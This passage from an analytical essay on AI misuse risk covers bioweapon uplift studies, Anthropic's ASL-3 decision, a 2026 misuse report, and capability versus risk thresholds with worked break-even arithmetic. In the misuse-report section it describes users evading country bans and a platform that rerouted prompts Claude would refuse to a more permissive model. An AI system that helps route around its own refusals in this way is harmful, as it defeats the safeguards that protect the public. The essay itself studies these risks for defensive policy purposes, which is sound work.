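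A second group would see a random number from a spun wheel instead of a score. That number would carry no information, so any difference between the estimates of people who saw high and low numbers would be due to anchoring. The researchers could test for the opposite error by showing a random half of a third group the death toll from past biological attacks, and the other half the toll from natural epidemics, before asking for any estimate. They could also ask everyone for a range as well as a best guess. If the ranges narrowed more after a score of 56.4% than after "a little over half", the extra digits would be making people more confident than the other inputs justify.

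Specialists are scarce, but the experiment might not need many. *Anchoring effect* says 20 participants are enough for a classroom demonstration in which each person answers several questions, some with high anchors and some with low ones. Experts may be less suggestible about their own subject than students are about general knowledge, so a study of them would probably need to be larger. In the meantime, anyone collecting expert estimates can take the simple precaution of asking for the number of willing attackers, the chance of detection and the likely harm before showing anyone the score.

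## Cases in which the two approaches reached different conclusions

### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its new model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic designed this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons such as a pandemic virus. It didn't claim that Opus 4 could do this. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

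One of Anthropic's tests was a text-based uplift trial about acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI that June, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic hadn't published the scoring rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the test had this flaw.

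A developer that waited for a dangerous capability evaluation to prove that a model was dangerous might never act. Anthropic instead strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer rule the danger out. It also admitted that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

Ho and Berg found that the companies' tests were largely inconclusive. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common benchmarks, they thought only the Virology Capabilities Test came close to measuring the practical knowledge an attacker would need. In another, models have to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. The third consists largely of textbook-style questions, perhaps because its designers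 intended it mainly for research on making models forget dangerous information.

The companies described their other tests so briefly that readers had to trust the results, even though a developer has an incentive to find little risk. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, the most of any company, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk.

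None of this addressed the objections of the people most sceptical of the danger, who think the main obstacles are hand skills and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but thought they had limits, because virologists don't seem to consider hand skills much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Overall, they thought the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified.

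These two conclusions are compatible. Suppose that after the ten tests an analyst thought there was a 30% chance that Opus 4 could seriously help a novice. She couldn't conclude either that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. She and a sceptic could agree on the 30% and still disagree about whether to use the safeguards, because that decision also depends on what the safeguards cost and how bad an attack would be.

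OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they couldn't rule out helping people with little scientific background, Hindustan Times reports. The Active Site trial later provided a partial check on Anthropic's decision, since its participants used Opus 4 among other models. In the researchers' later analysis of all five tasks, novices' success rate on a typical task rose by an estimated factor of about 1.4. The 95% range ended at 2.62, so a fivefold rise is unlikely. But Anthropic's fivefold threshold applied to scores on a written exercise, and better plans don't necessarily lead to more finished experiments. Even if Opus 4 were harmless, that wouldn't show the decision was wrong, because someone who takes precautions whenever the chance of danger is 30% should expect them to be unnecessary seven times in ten.

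### RAND's dialogues and the review by Peppin and colleagues

Brent and McKelvey went further than Anthropic, arguing in a 2025 RAND paper that existing models already increased the risk of biological weapons. They studied the Norwegian extremist's bomb and past efforts to document how to make contagious viruses, and identified which elements of a successful technical project a language model can describe. In dialogues with them, three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave accurate instructions.

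Peppin and colleagues had concluded shortly before that the available evidence didn't support the popular concern. Of the four studies they reviewed on planning an attack, only one made a strong claim of danger. It observed small groups of students using chatbots and concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible", but it had no comparison group with only the internet. The other three studies made that comparison. RAND's 2024 study and OpenAI's trial both had null results, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3.

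Peppin and colleagues describe all three comparisons as non-significant, which goes slightly too far, because their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The three studies also weren't fully independent, since the contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in each.

The two papers disagree less about facts than their conclusions suggest. A model can give accurate instructions even if people who use it plan no better than people with a search engine, perhaps because the instructions were already online or because the users asked the wrong questions. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues show what a model can explain but not how much further a person would get with it, so as evidence of uplift they have the same weakness as the student study.

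The two papers have one real factual disagreement. Peppin and colleagues call the need for training, equipment and materials a formidable barrier, and cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Brent and McKelvey think assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, because a model can explain more of what makes a technical project succeed than sceptics assume. A laboratory trial can test this, but nobody had run a large one when the papers came out.

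The two papers also differ in the evidence they require. Peppin and colleagues want controlled comparisons and a threat model that covers every step of an attack. Brent and McKelvey consider accurate instructions and the example of an amateur who mastered difficult chemistry enough to show that the barrier can fail.

The evidence in the two papers should change an analyst's estimate only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. An analyst starts with a 50% belief that the models of the time doubled a novice's chance of success. She reads two small studies, each with a 25% chance of detecting a doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and both find nothing. Her estimate falls to 38%. Then she learns that the models give accurate instructions. She would expect this with 95% probability if the models had that effect and 70% if they didn't, so her estimate rises to 46%. With the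 same evidence, a starting estimate of 10% would fall to about 9%, and one of 80% would fall to 77%.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from where each side places the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues expect people who claim a risk to demonstrate it, and because the evidence of danger is weak, they conclude that current models pose no immediate risk. Brent and McKelvey put the burden on people who claim safety, and warn that flawed assessments could make an attack more likely. But Peppin and colleagues also criticise the existing studies as immature and poorly documented. If they are right, the null results in those studies can't provide much reassurance either.

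Later results support parts of both papers. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria, and two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with one of the hardest laboratory stages for a particular virus, according to Hindustan Times. Brent and McKelvey would have predicted these findings, while Peppin and colleagues would have predicted the null result of the Active Site trial.

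Peppin and colleagues also advised policymakers to pay more attention to AI built specifically for biology than to general-purpose models. That advice has held up better than their view that the brittleness of such tools limited the danger. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used one of these tools to design the bacteria-infecting viruses described earlier.

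### The September 2026 misuse report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. In all five, people got around the company's ban on use in certain countries.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, planned at a military institute | Edited later write-ups of the research | Blocked help with the grant application |
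| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work on weaker models |
| How viruses of the smallpox family evade immunity | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Didn't block it |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, aimed at new medicines | Helped build the catalogue and design software | Mostly didn't block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly didn't block it |

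Volz reports in the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company shut the work down. Anthropic did ban the accounts, but its automated filter had stopped only the first request outright. In that case, the operator of the researchers' platform was back within days and had built a system that sent prompts to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse them.

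Anthropic also said that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models, including Opus 4, to be well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer say this of its newest models. Volz's summary leaves out the word "sophisticated", so the finding seems to contradict the Opus 4 decision, which was about novices. A model might help a novice copy a known weapon but offer little to a trained virologist.

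Several scientists thought the added risk was still small. In a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect of models like Claude on current risk relatively limited. He expected this to change as AI designed for biology improves. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson reports that the virologist Marc Eloit said none of Anthropic's examples needed AI, though he thought AI would put the methods within reach of more people. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI sped up the knowledge work in these cases, but someone would still have to do the physical work.

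Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told the New York Times that a chatbot offers a malicious user much more than a web search does, because the user can keep coming back with new problems. He and Endy could both be right if practical skill is the main obstacle.

Anthropic's own account of the bird flu case fits Endy's view. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical, which is unsurprising because the researcher had only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 5 did more in the smallpox-family case, supplying the central hypothesis and the experimental design. But drafting a grant application is far from completing the experiments, and Anthropic doesn't report how good the application was.

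Anthropic and Endy were mostly answering different questions. Endy was estimating how much current chatbots add to the risk. Anthropic was deciding how to protect its newest models when it couldn't be sure how much they might help a skilled user. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, which Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon "or will within two to three years". That wording blurs the distinction between the two questions, and Endy could have agreed with it.

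### What the misuse cases reveal about intent

Anthropic says the people in its five cases are working scientists and that it doesn't claim they meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company doesn't know whether the virus research at the military institute was "meant to be weaponised".

Others were more certain. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson argued that the only reason to do the research on the mosquito-borne virus today is to threaten or do harm. Jetelina was sceptical about what AI can do but took the cases as proof that people are trying to use it for harm. Jetelina also described the venom project as making toxins more dangerous, though Anthropic says the project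 had an explicit therapeutic goal.

The virologist Kristian Andersen took the opposite view. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article on the dispute, reports that he told *Science* that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology. Scientists often study mutations that already occur in nature to learn how a virus spreads or causes disease.

Wain-Hobson replied that researchers doing ordinary science wouldn't hide who they are. But everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, whatever they are working on, so hiding it is almost no evidence of weapons work (the likelihood ratio is about 1). When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

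Other details are more informative. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 2% of such research groups work for a weapons programme, and that half of those would give this instruction, compared with 5% of the others. The instruction would then raise the chance that this group works for a weapons programme from 2% to about 17%. That is a good reason to investigate, but the group would probably still be innocent.

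Even a complete record of someone's conversations might not show whether their research is linked to a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that most of the scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The people who ran the programme intended to make weapons, but a scientist who didn't know that couldn't have revealed it to a chatbot. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said that linking research to a weapons programme would require evidence about the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and the country's other activities. Developers have little of this evidence, although they may see unpublished work that governments don't know about.

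The cases also can't show how common such attempts are, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples, can't count users who avoided detection, and doesn't give its total number of users. Inglesby similarly says that nobody knows how many past biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, and how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too hard.

None of the five cases involved a lone novice who wanted to cause mass death, the kind of attacker that matters most in the argument about uplift. That doesn't show such people are rare, since they may use other models or never ask a model for help. The report is therefore almost no evidence of how many novices would attempt an attack. It is better evidence that scientists linked to states want American models for research with possible military uses, and that they keep finding ways to get access.

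Anthropic proposes offering the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. It concluded that a filter can't reliably identify intent in advanced biology, and that restricting access is the only safe way to offer these abilities. Weber also wants to limit access to trusted researchers. Anthropic based its case for restricting the models on capability tests, but deciding whom to trust requires the kind of evidence that actor-centred analysts use.

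The argument about how much AI adds to the risk continued in October, when War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* took a middle position. It argued that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses, but can't invent a virus from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make one.

### How the three disagreements differ

Only the third dispute was about intent. In the first two, people who thought the risk was low mostly argued that laboratory work is hard, and said little about how many people want to attack. They disagreed with the other side about how much a model's knowledge helps in a laboratory, which is a question about capability. By contrast, someone who thinks attackers would choose bombs anyway could accept everything Brent and McKelvey claim about the models and still estimate a low risk.

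The disputes would also affect a risk estimate differently. Anthropic and a critic of its Opus 4 decision could use the same estimate and disagree only about when to act on it. Brent and McKelvey would probably give a higher estimate than Peppin and colleagues, but a large laboratory trial with a control group should bring the two estimates closer. In the third case, two analysts could agree about everything Claude did and still disagree greatly about the risk, if one thinks the scientists work for a weapons programme and the other thinks they are doing ordinary research. Resolving that disagreement would take evidence from outside the conversations, such as who funds the institute and what else it does, rather than better capability tests.

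## Using test results to decide without a risk estimate

A developer that uses capability thresholds can decide how to protect a model without knowing how likely an attack is. It chooses the threshold and the safeguards in advance. The threshold might be the ability to coach someone with a science degree through making a weapon. When the test results arrive, the developer only has to judge whether the model has reached that threshold.

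### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 was a strict version of this rule. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Setting the rule early gives developers time to build safeguards, some of which take a long time. It also makes it harder for them to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that its risks are acceptable after all.

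Developers test only at intervals, so a threshold needs a margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in training scale between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. The company dropped this in October 2024 because it couldn't predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and required its staff to argue instead that a model was far enough from the threshold. There was a good reason for this change, since fixed tests can miss new dangers, but it left more to the judgement of people who already know the results.

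### Why not set a limit on the risk itself?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, another name for risk tolerances. A developer might set a risk threshold by deciding, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

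They consider this more principled because people care about harm, and a capability threshold might concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. Expected deaths or dollars also provide a common unit for comparing different dangers. With capability thresholds alone, a developer could accept ten times as much risk from biology as from hacking without noticing.

Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a limit on estimated risk rewards developers for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the risk tolerance mainly to choose the capability threshold. A company would first state how much risk it accepts. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level would help determine the threshold, which the company would mainly rely on when deciding about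 particular models.

The threshold is still based on an uncertain estimate, but outsiders can examine that estimate before a release depends on it. The disadvantage is that a mistake affects every model until someone corrects it. If the company overestimates the number of willing attackers tenfold, for example, its threshold will be too strict. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause great harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can also make thresholds too strict.

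The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reached a similar position in February 2025. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares AI with aviation, where regulators can set numerical limits because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no such record, may fail in new ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, though it accepts that they can miss how people use a model after release.

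These reasons are stronger for epidemics than for ordinary cyberattacks, which happen often enough for forecasters to check their estimates. The forum also represents companies that a numerical limit would bind. Koessler and colleagues had no such interest and reached a similar view, but the forum drew on their paper, so the agreement is only partly independent.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the opinions of 166 experts on such rules, collected in autumn 2024. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The lowest-rated statement, at −1.43, was that AI companies alone should set thresholds. About a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

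Private-sector respondents were neutral on Koessler and colleagues' main proposal, which is to base capability thresholds on risk tolerances (−0.08), while other respondents tended to agree with it (0.70). The others also agreed more strongly that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.46, compared with 0.67). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these differences depend on few people. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea.

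### The break-even argument

For some decisions a very rough idea of the risk is enough. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would lower the probability of a harm of size H by p. It is worth buying if

p × H > C

so the break-even probability is C / H. For a $50 million safeguard against a $100 billion harm, that is 0.05%. One analyst might think the safeguard would lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points and another by 3 points. They differ by a factor of 30, but both should buy it.

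Here p is the amount of risk the safeguard removes over the period its cost covers. If a model adds 0.08 percentage points to the yearly risk and the safeguard would remove half of that, p is 0.04% and the safeguard isn't worth $50 million a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive similarly rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change it.

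The argument also shows which test results matter to a decision. In Righetti's model, AI coaching adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. Suppose a dangerous AI model would add that much and an epidemic would do $100 billion of harm, which is probably far too low a figure. The dangerous model would then add $900 million to the expected yearly harm. If a $50 million safeguard would prevent the whole increase, it is worth buying when the chance that the AI model is dangerous is above about 5.6% ($50 million divided by $900 million).

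The analyst in the earlier examples starts at 10%, so she should buy the safeguard before seeing any test results. A high score on the easy test would raise her belief to 15% without changing her decision. A low score would lower it to 1.4%, and she could save the money. For a colleague who starts at 2%, a high score on the easy test would raise his belief only to about 3%, so he still wouldn't buy the safeguard. A high score on the more demanding test would raise it to 16%, and he would buy it. A test can therefore change a risk estimate a lot without changing the decision, or change the estimate only a little and still change the decision.

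If the plausible range for p includes the break-even point, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each part of the range. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is about 0.5%, ten times the break-even probability, so she should buy the safeguard. When a safeguard is cheap, uncertainty about the risk is often a reason to buy it. This works only if she has some reason to take the 1% seriously, since anyone can justify almost any safeguard by imagining a high enough upper estimate.

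### The probability hidden in a threshold

One objection is that a threshold implies a probability even if nobody states it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some risk, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. A developer that adds a $50 million safeguard at one level of ability, but not below it, is acting as if the safeguard's expected benefit first exceeds $50 million at that level. When Anthropic set one of its test thresholds for Claude Opus 4 at five times the baseline score, it likewise treated a score four times the baseline as tolerable on that test.

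Unstated probabilities can also contradict each other, and a developer may not notice until it writes them down. Suppose a developer adds a $50 million safeguard at its biology threshold, where the harm would be $100 billion, and another $50 million safeguard at its cyber threshold, where the harm would be $1 billion. To justify their cost, the safeguards must reduce the probability of harm by at least 0.05 and 5 percentage points, respectively. If its staff estimate that each would reduce it by about 1 percentage point, the biology threshold is too high and the cyber threshold is too low.

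The objection is correct, but buying the safeguard implies only that p is above 0.05%, which takes much less evidence to defend than an estimate of 0.4%. Companies may also add safeguards because of the law or their reputation, in which case we can infer little from the decision about what they think the risk is.

Developers can sometimes decide how much protection a model needs by ranking it against another model. If a developer already protects one model, and a new one does better on every test and gives novices more help in a trial, the new one should get at least as much protection. This doesn't require a probability, but it assumes the developer was right about how much protection the first model needed. The same reasoning is riskier when a developer uses it to justify weaker safeguards, because a new model could be no more dangerous than a rival that has no safeguards and both could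 still be unsafe.

A developer also needs less evidence for a decision it can reverse. Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million a year, and a laboratory trial will report in three months. Using the safeguard until then costs $12.5 million. If the trial is reassuring, the developer can remove the safeguard, and if not, it has avoided three months of exposure. The break-even probability is still 0.05% per year, but a mistake costs much less than it would under a ten-year commitment. Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, so a worrying trial result would come too late.

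Neither reply helps much when the response is very expensive. The costs in this table are invented:

| Response | Cost | Break-even probability, $100 billion harm | Break-even probability, $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | $50 million | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| A six-week delay | $1 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cancelling a model | $20 billion | 20% | 0.2% |

In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the estimates for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic ran from 0.005% to 1%. If estimates of how much risk each response would remove covered the same range, everyone in it would support the extra safeguards against a $10 trillion harm, but they would disagree about the delay and the cancellation. Cancelling the model requires a probability of 0.2% for that harm and 20% for the smaller one. It would also give up whatever good the model could do, which is at least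 as hard to estimate.

In November 2026, Anthropic pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. A company can take expensive steps like these without publishing a risk figure, especially if they are temporary.

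A regulator would find it harder to impose the same cost on a company that objected. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training or release when they judge the risks unacceptable. A company facing losses of billions would want to know what "unacceptable" means, and saying that the regulator couldn't rule out such a risk would be a weak answer if the same were true of every new model.

### What Anthropic requires

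In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps capability thresholds but makes them less decisive.

It has four thresholds, none of them specifically for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, as in the Opus 4 decision. The higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

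For the lower threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation sets a limit on risk, but Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase would be significant.

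Anthropic no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Suppose five companies have similar models, and attackers turned away by one can use another. With invented numbers, a $50 million safeguard at one company might lower the probability of a $100 billion harm by only 0.02 percentage points, a benefit of $20 million. The same safeguard at all five might lower it by 0.9 points, a benefit of $900 million at a total cost of $250 million. Under the break-even rule, the safeguard would be worthwhile if all five companies adopted it, but not if one did so alone.

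Anthropic still says that if it had a clear lead over its competitors, it would delay a model capable of automating AI research until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. In other situations, it reserves the right to pause.

The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must discuss the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

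This brings Anthropic closer to estimating risk, but the policy doesn't require a probability. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that the reports "quantify risk", but the section headings on misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe the danger in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". People can agree on a verdict in words even when they dispute the method used to reach it. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned how a risk report reached its conclusion but agreed that the risk was low.

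The reports exist partly because thresholds get harder to apply as models approach them. A threshold saves the most work when a model is clearly below it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

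### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise bases decisions on capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

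A high enough rating was sufficient to determine the decision under the old rule, but under the new one the decision depends on how well the safeguards work. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how sure OpenAI has to be. The same rating could go with very different risks, depending on whether the safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests or 99.9%.

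OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Its researchers expect such thresholds to change as society adapts. This makes sense if a threshold stands for a level of risk, because the same ability is less dangerous once defences improve. But someone then has to judge how much less dangerous it is, which again requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

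Under the EU's AI Act, measures to manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose models must take account of both severity and probability, as Koessler and colleagues note. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, are asked to estimate both for each major risk and to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. They may add risk estimates or other measures to those definitions.

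Signing the code is voluntary, but companies use it to show they comply with the Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the code and a California law, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Risk estimates under the code don't have to be numerical. A company can describe a harm as unlikely but severe without saying whether "unlikely" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. If the harm would cost $100 billion and a $50 million safeguard would prevent it, the safeguard is worth buying at the first probability but not at the second.

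## Tying test scores to a stated risk tolerance

A developer could start by stating how much risk it will accept, rather than calling a harm "unlikely", and then work out which test score would indicate a risk above that limit. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published a detailed method for doing this. Analysts using it have to estimate how many people will attack, how often they will try, how much damage they will do, and how much an AI model would help them succeed.

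### A tolerance and two kinds of indicator

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says a risk tolerance should cover both probability and severity, such as less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. If nobody can put a number on the severity, a developer can describe the harm in words and limit only its probability. For example, it might accept no more than a 10% chance a year that someone uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure.

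They think regulators should set the limit, as in aviation. American rules require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of non-stop flying for one aircraft.

The model's test score is the main key risk indicator. Key control indicators could include how many conversations a month get past the safeguards or how hard it would be to steal the model. The developer sets the thresholds in pairs, so that when the score reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level. Any two of the risk tolerance, the score and the required safeguards determine the third.

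In a fictional example, Campos and colleagues suppose that a model scores 60% on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking exercises. The developer must then protect the model at a specified security level so that the yearly chance of $500 million in damage stays below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about that score later the same year. A developer that can't provide the required protection must pause development. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a similar promise, but in this example the threshold would come from an explicit risk calculation.

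### From scenario to threshold

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the calculation. Analysts first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. For cyberattacks, SaferAI got 560 possible combinations from standard lists of these. That was far too many to model, so it kept a few plausible ones, most of which had been common in the past. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, but the researchers accept this bias because they look only 12 months ahead.

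For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage from a successful attack. Dividing the attack into steps makes it easier to match each step to a test, but it leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for.

The analysts then set a baseline, the risk without AI, mostly from records of past attacks. An expert reviews the numbers. To test this review, SaferAI planted false values for three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and a reviewer who catches planted errors may still miss unintentional ones.

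Next they choose the key risk indicators. For its cyber models, SaferAI looked at two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI grade the answers. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them.

Experts then estimate how each factor would change. They see a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop working malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss and revise their answers, and the analysts repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty.

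Finally, a simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range of estimates for yearly damage at each level of ability.

To see how a tolerance becomes a threshold, suppose a developer decides that its model should add at most $50 million a year to the expected damage from ransomware. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test score | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly damage | Added by AI | Attackers safeguards must stop |
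|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 5 | 2% | $2m | $20m | none | none |
| 20% | 105 | 5 | 2.4% | $2m | $25m | $5m | none |
| 40% | 120 | 6 | 3% | $2m | $43m | $23m | none |
| 60% | 150 | 8 | 4% | $2.5m | $120m | $100m | 50% |
| 80% | 200 | 10 | 6% | $3m | $360m | $340m | 85% |

If damage rises in a straight line between the rows, AI adds $50 million at a score of about 47%, the highest score the developer can accept without safeguards. For a model that scores 60%, safeguards must keep half of the attackers from using it, assuming the ones they stop do no more damage than before. If the best available safeguards stop 85% of attackers, the developer can release a model that scores at most 80%.

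From the first row to the last, the chance of success triples, but expected damage rises 18-fold because the other three factors also rise.

Experts will disagree about these numbers. An expert who thinks AI would add three times as much damage at every score would set the threshold at about 33%, while one who thinks it would add a third as much would set it at about 64%. Leading models' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to about 60% between February and October 2025, and at that pace models would go from the lower threshold to the higher one in only about six months. The experts would disagree much more about safeguards. For a model that scores 60%, the first expert would require safeguards that stop 83% of attackers, and the second would require no safeguards.

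The example uses expected damage, as SaferAI's published cyber models do, and this can hide rare disasters. Suppose all the experts agree that a power grid attack causing $10 billion in damage happens about once a century, which makes the expected damage $100 million a year. SaferAI's simulation varies the factors only to reflect the experts' uncertainty, so every run would give $100 million. A reader could easily conclude that $500 million in damage was impossible, when each year there is a 1% chance of $10 billion.

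Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. They also mention adding a second layer of simulation for random variation from year to year, which they left out for simplicity. That layer would be essential for epidemics, where rare events account for most of the expected deaths.

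### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI had tried the expert estimates on a small scale in early 2025. Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity to a two-hour online workshop, and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. That left five people's answers on the hardest task.

The experts considered one step of one attack. A criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now has to develop and install malware. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated what it would be if the group had a model that could solve Cybench exercises up to a certain difficulty, and spent 15 minutes on each of five exercises. They worked in two groups, whose final estimates average out as follows:

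| Fastest human team's time on the hardest exercise the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

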